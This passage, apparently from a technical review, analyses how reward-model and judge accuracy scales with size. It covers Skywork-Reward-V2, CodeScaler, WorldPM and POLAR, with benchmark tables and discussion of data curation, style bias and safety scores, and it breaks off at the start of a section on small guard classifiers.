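A judge with a strong position bias may still have learned something about content. Suppose a pairwise judge gives answer B a probability of 0.8 when B comes second, and answer A a probability of 0.7 when A comes second. It chooses the second position both times. But B's average probability over the two orders is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, so the judge slightly favours B once the effect of position cancels out. Developers could average TinyRM's probabilities in this way, with twice the computation per comparison. A generative judge that outputs only a letter would give two contradictory verdicts, which would hide its slight preference for B.

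## Skywork-Reward-V2: one training set, sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion

Liu and colleagues trained seven scalar reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on the same 26 million preference pairs. Most comparisons between small and large reward models also vary the training data, a problem this series largely avoids. The smallest of the seven has 0.6 billion parameters, so the series comes close to a controlled test of how much accuracy reward models lose below one billion.

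For the models built on Qwen3, all trained on the same data, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rises from 70.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3% at 8 billion. Better data or a different base model can change the average by a similar amount. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's average matches that of several earlier models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

### Building the training set

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text from language models. Information seeking and programming together account for about 73% of the tasks, mathematics for 7.5% and reasoning for 2.2%.

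The careful labelling started with the 80,000 pairs of the earlier Skywork collection and grew to about a million over eight rounds. Human annotators checked some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled many more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers then trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-labelled ones, and searched for more pairs like those it misjudged. For each test pair, they retrieved up to $k$ similar pairs, where

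$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

and $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the human label. A misjudged pair brought in eight similar ones, while a pair with $p = 0.8$ brought in two.

Language models working alone reproduced the careful human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With the human examples and the targeted search, they reached 93% and 84%. People working without language models reached 81% and 76%.

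Two reward models did most of the filtering for the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The first was the best model from the eight rounds, and the second was trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label matched the second model's choice and also matched the choice of either the first model or the language models. Human reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels in a sample of the kept pairs.

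Liu and colleagues do not say which base model these two filters use, although they used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for a preliminary training run. If the filters were also Llama models of that size, the smallest models in the series learned partly from a larger model's judgments, as TinyRM did. Labels kept by a Llama filter might also be easier for other Llama models to learn, which could favor Llama in comparisons between base models.

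Curating the training pairs mattered more than adding more of them. In tests on an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data did not improve the model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers did not repeat this test with a smaller model, so it is unknown how many pairs a 0.6-billion-parameter judge needs.

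### How controlled the comparison is

All seven models use the Bradley-Terry loss, score one answer at a time, and train in batches of 10,240 pairs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. One pass through the data takes about 2,540 updates.

The final models share one learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others, because during development the researchers used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for 8-billion-parameter models and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for smaller ones. They also report only one run per model. The Llama models are a weaker test of the effect of size than the Qwen3 models, because the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models come from Llama 3.2 and the 8-billion-parameter model comes from Llama 3.1.

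Overlap between the training data and the benchmarks could also inflate the scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts had already been removed from the starting collection. Liu and colleagues then removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with any benchmark prompt. They also searched prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, used a language model to dismiss coincidental matches, and found no further overlap.

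Outsiders cannot check this because the dataset is not public. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, adds that word matching misses paraphrased questions. Wang looked for indirect signs of overfitting in JudgeBench's 154 knowledge pairs, whose prompts tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times. A judge that assesses the answer should perform the same when that instruction and the repeated letters are removed.

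Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.9 for the Qwen3 model of the same size, similar to the drops of 5.5 and 5.8 for two earlier Skywork models. It fell by 13.6 points for an experimental Llama model also trained on the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed. That model may have overfitted to the template, so its higher scores are poor evidence about the effects of size or data. The drops for the two models trained on 26 million pairs were not unusual, but the test covered only one template and no model below 8 billion parameters.

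Leaked test questions are unlikely to fully explain why larger models score higher. Leakage would probably exaggerate the benefit of size, since larger models can memorise more, but the benefit is largest on RewardBench 2, which appeared only in June 2025 and consists mostly of new prompts.

### Scores by size

PPE has two rows, one for human votes and one for checkable correctness.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
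|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 64.3 | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| PPE votes | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 77.3 |
| PPE correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 80.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
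| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 85.8 |

The steps between sizes are unequal, so a fair comparison needs the gain per doubling. If accuracy rises from $a_1$ to $a_2$ as size grows from $n_1$ to $n_2$, this is

$$\frac{a_2-a_1}{\log_2(n_2/n_1)}$$

From 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, the average score rises by 4.3 points, or about 2.9 points per doubling in size. The gain per doubling falls to about 2.1 points from 1.7 to 4 billion and 1.5 points from 4 to 8 billion. The share of errors eliminated per doubling also shrinks, from about 10% to 9% and then 7%, so the limited room for improvement near 100% does not fully explain the slowdown.

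The smallest models therefore benefit most from extra parameters. If the trend continues below 0.6 billion, halving the size to 300 million would reduce the score by about 3 points or more, to 68% or lower.

The Llama models scale differently, gaining about 3.0 points per doubling from 1 to 3 billion parameters and 6.1 from 3 to 8 billion. The change from Llama 3.2 to 3.1 may account for part of the larger gain.

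JudgeBench scores do not rise steadily with model size. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 69.5%, below the 72.9% of the 1.7-billion-parameter one. These figures give JudgeBench's four subjects equal weight, but Zhilin Wang points out that the official score weights every pair equally. By that count, the four Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, get 232, 248, 239 and 251 of the 350 pairs right. The 4-billion-parameter model is only nine pairs behind the 1.7-billion-parameter one, which is well within sampling error.

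On a private test set, Liu and colleagues also found that the Qwen3 models agreed with human judgments 71.0% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters and 75.6% at 4 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed 81.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 74.3%. Liu and colleagues did not report a result for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

### Converting RewardBench 2 scores to pairs

RewardBench 2 shows the largest gap between the Qwen3 models, at 61.3% for 0.6 billion parameters and 78.2% for 8 billion. Most of its questions use the best-of-four format, so these scores look lower than pairwise accuracy would. If the three comparisons are independent, the accuracy $p$ per comparison is the cube root of the score:

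$$p_{0.6\text{B}} = 0.613^{1/3} \approx 0.85, \qquad p_{8\text{B}} = 0.782^{1/3} \approx 0.92$$

As with RewardMATH, the comparisons are not independent because they share one right answer, so the cube root overestimates accuracy on pairs. It converts the 25% expected from guessing to 63% on pairs, when guessing would get 50%.

In a more realistic model, each answer's score varies independently along the same bell curve, shifted upwards for the right answer. This model converts the two scores to about 80% and 90%. These figures are still rough, because the averages combine six domains and Ties has its own scoring rule. Under both conversions, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge makes about twice as many errors per comparison as the 8-billion-parameter one.

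### Safety, mathematics and code

The next table breaks down some of the results by subject. The RMB figures are for the lists with one winner and several losers.

| Slice | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 96.7 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 69.1 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 82.8 |
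| Factuality, RewardBench 2 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 76.2 | 84.6 |
| Mathematics, RewardBench 2 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 59.6 | 69.4 | 77.6 |
| Mathematics, JudgeBench | 82.1 | 83.9 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Code, JudgeBench | 59.5 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 78.6 |

Safety accuracy rises with every increase in size. On RewardBench 2, the 0.6-billion-parameter model fails on 15.6% of safety prompts, 2.6 times the 6.0% failure rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With 450 prompts, that difference is too large to be sampling error. The small model's 84.4% accuracy is still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it has learned a good deal about when to refuse.

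Factuality improves even more, by 21.6 points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. All four models were trained on the same preference data with the same loss function, so this fits the hypothesis that small judges lack stored facts.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the two model families differ. The Qwen3 models gain only 5.4 points with size on RewardBench 2, less than the sampling error on its 183 mathematics prompts, and nothing on JudgeBench. The Llama models gain 18.0 points on RewardBench 2 and 16.1 on JudgeBench. Qwen3's small models may already be good at mathematics for their size. With the same reward data, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 12 points higher on RewardBench 2 mathematics than the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

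Higher scores on the test are possible, despite the small gain among the Qwen3 models. Malik and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a generative judge on the same mathematics prompts, and it scored 89.8%, about 13 points above the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gemini differs from the scalar models in too many ways to isolate the value of writing out intermediate steps, but the comparison is consistent with a limit on what the scalar models can work out in one pass.

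The JudgeBench code results are too noisy to show a trend, because the benchmark has only 42 code pairs and each is worth 2.4 points. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retested the three larger Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on RM-Bench. Code scores changed little with size, at 72.3%, 74.4% and 73.6%, while mathematics rose from 71.4% to 75.0%, safety from 92.9% to 96.5%, and chat from 69.6% to 80.6%.

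### Reliance on style

The series also adds to the evidence on surface cues, since model size matters more when those cues favor the wrong answer. When the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, RM-Bench scores rise from 54.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 70.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Scores rise only from 90.3% to 91.9% when the right answer is more elaborate.

Under the bell-curve model of style and correctness, these scores imply that the effect of correctness rises from 0.71 standard deviations in the smaller model to 0.96 in the larger one, while the effect of style falls from 0.59 to 0.44. The smaller model identifies right answers less reliably and gives more weight to style. By contrast, scalar judges trained specifically to resist cues did so about equally well at every size, so small judges may need that training more than large ones do.

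### What better data can replace

The 0.6-billion-parameter model averages 70.9%, about the same as the first Skywork series, whose two 8-billion-parameter versions average 69.1% and 70.1% and whose two 27-billion-parameter versions average 70.5% and 71.2%. An older 1.8-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM2 family averages 58.8%. The new 1.7-billion-parameter model averages 75.2%, higher than the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters and averages 73.8%.

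The new data also help a small general-purpose model. On RewardBench, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scores about 10 points higher than TinyRM's 400-million-parameter general-purpose model, which was trained on roughly a hundredth as many pairs.

Two reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 give a more direct estimate of the effect of data. Liu and colleagues trained one on their curated pairs, and it averages 74.0%. The other, an earlier model from another team, averages about 66%. The difference of about 8 points is close to what the Qwen3 models gain from a thirteenfold increase in size. The teams' training methods also differed, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

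Models with similar average scores can still differ widely on individual benchmarks and skills. The new 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 3 to 10 points higher than the later of the two earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork models on five benchmarks, but 7.9 points lower on RewardBench and 10.5 points lower on RewardBench 2. Its mathematics score on RewardBench 2 is slightly higher than that of the earlier 70-billion-parameter model (71.6% against 69.9%), but its safety score is much lower (84.4% against 96.4%).

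Better data also raises the scores of larger models. On all seven benchmarks, the smallest of the four Qwen3 models scores lowest in its family, as does the smallest of the three Llama models. Data curation can make a small reward model as good as an older large one, but there is no sign here that it lets a small model catch up with a large one trained on the same data.

### The effect of the base model

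Trained on the same preference data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averages 85.8% and the Qwen3 model of the same size averages 79.3%. This 6.5-point difference is larger than the 4.1 points Qwen3 gains from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The controlled experiments by Malik and colleagues give little support to the idea that Llama 3.1 is a better starting point for reward models. With their combined training data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72.8% on RewardBench 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 73.3%. When Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models on their own data, Llama scored 84.1% and Qwen scored 67.2%.

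Llama's large advantage therefore seems specific to the Skywork data. One possible cause is that a Llama-based reward model filtered the data. Zhilin Wang suggests another, that test questions Llama 3.1 had already seen interacted with the preference data. Neither explains why the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 also did well on the Skywork data, averaging 82.8%. Until someone can inspect the dataset, the Qwen3 models are the safer guide to the effect of size.

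The choice of base model also affects the scores of small reward models. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averages 76.3% on the same data, 4 points more than Llama 3.2 at the same nominal size and also more than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averages 77.1%, so a fourfold increase in size adds less than a point. However, the 1-billion-parameter version is labelled as instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow users' requests, and the larger one is not.

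Instruction tuning can improve the score more than a large increase in model size. Malik and colleagues got 64.9% on RewardBench 2 from the base 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 72.8% from its instruction-tuned version, a gain of 7.9 points. Moving to the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, which is almost nine times larger, added another 3.3 points, for a score of 76.1%.

### CodeScaler: a series for code

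Zhu and colleagues extended three of the Qwen3 reward models into a series for code, called CodeScaler, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a language model to write programs, with unit tests as the reward, and built 52,574 pairs from its attempts. Each pair has one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one. They added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem, so that the reward models would learn to check whether a program fits its task.

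The next table shows the results by size. The first two rows are averages over four programming benchmarks. The first row is for programs written by a policy trained with CodeScaler's reward, and the second is for programs CodeScaler picked from sets of eight written by another model. The remaining rows are RM-Bench scores.

| Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs from the trained policy | 35.4 | 37.2 | 38.6 |
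| Best-of-eight selection | 38.2 | 39.8 | 44.2 |
| Code, before the extra training | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Code, after it | 73.1 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| Mathematics, before the extra training | 71.4 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics, after it | 74.7 | 79.0 | 79.9 |

The code-specific data raised RM-Bench's code score by 0.8 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.9 at 4 billion and 3.3 at 8 billion. These differences are small for a set of 228 prompts, but they resemble the earlier finding that extra preference data did little to help small models judge difficult mathematics. If the pattern is real, specialised data widen the gap between small and large models in judging code.

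A small specialized reward model can still be more useful than a larger general-purpose one. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with the original 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward, and the policy averaged 29.3% on the programming benchmarks. The average rose to about 32% when they excluded malformed programs and adjusted the reward scores, as they did for CodeScaler. The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter CodeScaler scored 35.4%.

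The ranking reversed in best-of-eight selection, where the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 41.2% and the small specialist 38.2%. Specialised training therefore made up for the smaller size in only one of the two uses.

CodeScaler starts from the Skywork weights, so it is not an independent replication of the Skywork results, and it has no model below one billion parameters. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) covers that range with code reward models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their training data combined more than 350,000 code pairs, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, with over 110,000 general pairs. The paper also reports that performance improved with size.

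## WorldPM and POLAR: which distinctions improve with size

Average accuracy combines many kinds of judgment, and extra parameters don't improve all of them equally. Two series of reward models from 2025, WorldPM and POLAR, help distinguish them. The largest WorldPM model learned to recognise objectively correct answers, which smaller ones struggled to do, but a 7-billion-parameter model and one ten times its size scored almost the same on tests of taste and safety. POLAR's scaling law is smooth and was fitted to models as small as 50 million parameters, but the loss it predicts does not measure answer quality.

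### Early scaling results

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. They also varied the training data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, a model half the size needs about three times as much data to reach the same accuracy, and going from 400 million to 8 billion parameters raises accuracy by about 8 points.

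Size helped more with some distinctions than with others. The next table compares two of the reward models with people on three further tests.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting preferences between summaries of news articles | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Preferring a summary that a person had improved with small edits | 79.4 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Preferring a summary to a copy with the participants' roles reversed | 92.9 | 97.2 | not reported |

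The larger model made 61% fewer errors on reversed roles, but only 17% fewer on edited summaries and 11% fewer on news preferences. Reversing roles makes a summary plainly false, while preferences between news summaries are partly a matter of taste, and the larger model already agreed with people on those about as often as people agreed with each other. It was still biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

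Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, covered a wider range of model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They compared preference models (another name for reward models) with models trained to imitate good answers. Preference models had a larger advantage, and gained more from size, on tasks that rank answers by quality than on tasks that sort them into two classes. They also tried training on votes from public forums before fine-tuning. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, this earlier training helped models above about one billion parameters but not smaller ones.

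### How WorldPM was trained and tested

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained on forum votes at a much larger scale. They built 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair has two replies to the same question, and the reply with more net votes counts as better. They trained scalar reward models from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, all with the same loss, batch size and learning rate.

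Models trained on forum votes were surprisingly good at judging chatbot answers. In a preliminary trial, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs scored 84.4% on RewardBench. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3%, while Reddit pairs gave 77.0% and Quora pairs 69.0%.

The researchers tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets during training. Three contain deliberately flawed answers, which either have an inserted factual error or are fluent but off topic or incomplete. Six have answers that can be checked as correct or incorrect: one on mathematics, two on code, two on knowledge and one on following precise instructions. The other three are subjective, with labels from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators (HelpSteer2) or GPT-4 (RMB helpfulness).

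| What happened to the loss with more training data | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed answers | fell on all three | fell on all three | fell on all three |
| Answers with a checkable truth | fell on none | fell weakly on two, rose on others | fell on all six |
| Matters of taste | no downward trend | no downward trend | no downward trend |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved on a programming test and on instruction-following, but its loss rose on two harder tests, one on finding bugs and one on graduate-level science.

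Loss can rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a judge ranks 60% of pairs correctly, with a score gap of 0.5 on every pair. Its average loss is 0.67. If further training widens every gap to 2 without changing any ranking, the loss rises to 0.93, above the 0.69 of a judge that scores all answers equally. The 7-billion-parameter model may have become overconfident on the harder tests rather than less accurate.

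### What the results on checkable answers imply

Wang and colleagues describe the improvement on checkable answers as emergent, meaning that the ability appears only in larger models. They tested only three sizes, and the largest is ten times the size of the middle one, so the results can't show whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually.

The models learned only from forum votes, so the experiment also tests something narrower than the capacity to judge correctness, namely whether a model can learn to recognise correct answers from what forum users like. A small model can fail at that and still learn from more direct labels, as TinyRM's reasoning specialist did. CodeScaler, whose labels came from unit tests, improved with size, but even its smallest model scored far above chance. Zhu and colleagues report RM-Bench averages of 78.8% at 1.7 billion parameters, 82.9% at 4 billion and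 84.1% at 8 billion.

WorldPM's fine-tuning experiments give another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). They did this both with and without the forum training first. On the bug-finding test, where the smaller model's loss had risen during forum training, its accuracy after fine-tuning was higher with the forum stage on all three datasets:

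| 7-billion-parameter model, bug-finding pairs | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without forum training | 57.7 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| With forum training | 61.0 | 62.9 | 67.8 |

All three changes are gains, though each is within sampling error for 228 prompts. The model seems to have learned something useful about code that its test loss did not reflect.

Among models fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, earlier forum training raised average accuracy on eight tests with checkable answers by 2.6 points at 7 billion parameters and by 5.2 points at 72 billion. This supports the finding that larger models learn more about correctness from the same votes, although a flat loss is poor evidence that a small model has learned nothing. The researchers did not fine-tune the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which would have been the most informative case for small judges.

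### Style and matters of taste

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on subjective tests partly to style. They divided held-out forum pairs by whether the longer or the shorter reply had won. Very early in training, the model was 82% accurate when the longer reply had won, but only 57% accurate when the shorter one had. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

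Longer forum replies tend to get more votes, so preferring them is an easy rule that works on most pairs. To reduce its loss on the other pairs, the model has to find features that predict the winner regardless of length. But even the early model relied more on content than on length. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for RM-Bench, its accuracies of 82% and 57% correspond to an effect of 0.55 standard deviations from content and 0.37 from length.

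The models' judgments correlated with response length more strongly than the voters' choices did, but the correlation weakened with more data and larger models. Ordinary preference training therefore seems to leave small models more dependent on style than large ones, unlike training aimed at surface cues.

This could hurt a model on subjective tests whose labels favour long, heavily formatted answers. A judge that stops rewarding length would then disagree with the labels more often, even as it gets better at assessing content. To check, Wang and colleagues added style to the judge's verdict:

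$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two scores, and $Z$ contains the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The paper fits the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the test's own labels. After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it did slightly worse.

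However, correcting for style did not make the loss fall with more training. On HelpSteer2, the correction made little difference, which suggests that style did not much influence the trained annotators. The loss did not improve there either, so style can't be the whole explanation.

It is more plausible that the preferences of StackExchange voters differ more broadly from those of the people or models that produced the test labels. Larger models do judge matters of taste better when the training and test labels come from the same source, as in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues.

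*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides a more recent example, from creative writing. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit stories ranked by votes. They used its verdicts to train generative judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which they then used to train story-writing policies. The 32-billion-parameter judge also rated the policies. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, each doubling in size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the policy. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 69% of comparisons against a policy trained with a judge half the size. Because the same large judge supplied the labels and the ratings, the result shows that larger judges are better at training policies to match that judge's preferences. It is weak evidence about how well people would like the stories.

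WorldPM's models also differed in how well they selected answers. Each model picked the best of 256 answers to each prompt in Arena Hard, a benchmark graded by a language model. The 72-billion-parameter model's picks were clearly better than the 7-billion-parameter model's. Arena Hard's grader is instructed to prefer concise answers, which suits a reward model that has stopped rewarding length.

### Safety

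The next table gives safety accuracy for the models that had forum training before fine-tuning, with the style correction applied.

| Safety test | HelpSteer2, 7B | HelpSteer2, 72B | UltraFeedback, 7B | UltraFeedback, 72B | RLHFlow, 7B | RLHFlow, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench safety | 94.5 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| RM-Bench, harmful prompts | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
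| RM-Bench, harmless prompts that look harmful | 94.0 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| RMB harmlessness | 74.0 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 63.8 | 60.0 |

Most scores on the first three tests are so high that a larger model has little room to improve. Each model in the table misjudged only about 7 to 13 of RM-Bench's 441 safety prompts. The larger model did better on harmless prompts that look harmful and slightly worse on harmful ones, so it may have favored compliant responses more often without being better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

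The style correction may also make these tests look easier than they are. Its weights come from the test labels, and refusals are usually short. If the researchers fitted the weights separately for the harmful prompts, where refusing is always right, the correction could have favored short answers and raised the score regardless of how well the reward model judged. Without the correction, which a reward model in ordinary use doesn't have, the same models score 86% to 91% on RewardBench safety at 7 billion parameters and 83% to 91% at 72 billion.

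RMB harmlessness leaves much more room for improvement, yet the 72-billion-parameter model scores lower on all three datasets and in the three comparisons without forum training. The fine-tuning data mattered more than size. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy was 10 points lower with RLHFlow than with HelpSteer2, although RLHFlow has more than 100 times as many pairs. Some disagreements with RMB's labels may not be mistakes, since the labels often differ from human choices.

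During forum training, the loss on RMB harmlessness fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, levelled off at 7 billion and rose at 72 billion. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the largest model became more cautious about harmless questions that look harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game, because the answers might also apply to real weapons. The results after fine-tuning do not fit this explanation well, since the larger model handled RM-Bench's harmless prompts better than the smaller one.

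These results could mean that judging safety takes little capacity, or that the tests are too easy to show the benefits of size. Except for RMB, the tests are clearly too easy to compare models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. RMB results seem to depend more on the labels and training data. Smaller models still have room to improve on the easy tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss on RewardBench safety was still falling at the end of forum training, while the two larger models had levelled off at over 90% accuracy. Safety accuracy also rose with every increase in size in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. A few billion parameters seem to be enough for the safety distinctions in the older benchmarks, but capacity probably still matters below that size.

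### POLAR's power law

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did study models below one billion parameters. Their method, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), starts with a training stage that needs no preference labels. Two answers to a prompt, $a_1$ and $a_2$, come from one language model, and a third, $b$, comes from another. The reward model reads the prompt with two of the answers at a time and learns to give a higher score when both come from the same model:

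$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{\,r(a_1,b)-r(a_1,a_2)}\right)$$

The researchers then fine-tune POLAR on sets of three answers ranked by people. The best answer serves as a reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. To score a new answer, POLAR compares it with a good reference answer to the same prompt, which an ordinary scalar reward model doesn't have.

To measure the effect of size, Dou and colleagues trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. The loss on held-out data in the first stage closely followed a power law,

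$$L = 0.9 \cdot N^{-0.0425}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.989, which means it accounts for almost all the variation among the five models. The law gives the following losses, where guessing would give 0.693:

| Parameters | Loss under the law |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.424 |
| 400 million | 0.388 |
| 1 billion | 0.373 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.343 |

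Each doubling in size reduces the loss by about 2.9%. Halving the loss would require a model about 12 million times larger, if the law held that far. The five models show no sign of a size below which this kind of learning breaks down. But the loss falls by only 12% over the whole range, and with so few points other smooth curves might fit about as well.

The bigger limitation is that the loss measures how well a model can tell who wrote an answer, which it can often do from phrasing, layout or a habitual opening. The model can get steadily better at this without getting better at finding a false step in a proof or recognising an improper refusal.

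### How a smooth loss can hide a missing skill

Even when the labels reflect answer quality, the loss is an average over easy and hard pairs. Suppose 90% of pairs can be judged by relevance or fluency, and 10% require the judge to follow a derivation. The table shows the average loss for three imaginary judges.

| Judge | Loss on easy pairs | Loss on derivations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.69 (guessing) | 0.43 |
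| Medium | 0.33 | 0.69 (guessing) | 0.37 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The average loss falls by about 0.06 at each step, and a curve through the averages looks smooth, even though the first two judges cannot follow a derivation at all and the third can. A developer who saw only the average would not know that the small judge was guessing on a tenth of the pairs.

Similarly, in WorldPM, accuracy on held-out forum pairs rose with both data and model size, but the loss on checkable answers did not improve at 1.5 billion parameters.

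Preference tests can also miss differences between models. After fine-tuning, POLAR's versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed similarly on these tests and were only 1.3 points apart on science and mathematics questions. Yet policies trained with the larger version averaged 0.6 to 3.6 points higher across 20 benchmarks, depending on the policy.

### Extrapolating below one billion parameters

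WorldPM's smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters, almost four times as many as TinyRM's large version, so any conclusion drawn from it about judges below one billion parameters is an extrapolation. The safest is that training on forum votes probably would not make a smaller model from the same family better at recognising checkable answers, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve at this with 15 million pairs.

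It is riskier to assume that still smaller models would also detect deliberately flawed answers. A very small model seems able to detect an off-topic answer, since the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 could often do so without being trained as a judge. But detecting an inserted factual error requires the model to have stored the fact, and models below some size won't have.

It is also unclear whether forum training would be a good first stage for a small judge. The result from Askell and colleagues is discouraging, but it comes from older models and only 500 fine-tuning pairs. TinyRM's reasoning specialists were trained on more than 100 times as many. A direct test would be to train a 400-million-parameter model on the StackExchange pairs and then on TinyRM's reasoning and safety data, and compare it with the same model trained only on the TinyRM data.

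## Safety classifiers below one billion parameters

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or harmful. Developers use guards to block harmful requests before they reach a language model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. On standard English tests, guards from 2026 with 300 to 800 million parameters score within a few points of guards roughly 5 to 25 times their size.

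Labelling harm therefore seems to require little model capacity. Judging refusals is a different task. The harm-labelling cases closest to it are harmless texts that sound dangerous, and small guards lose more accuracy on these. Their failures on fine-grained categories and changed policies have more to do with training data and where a guard sets the boundary between safe and harmful than with model size.

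### Labelling harm and judging refusals

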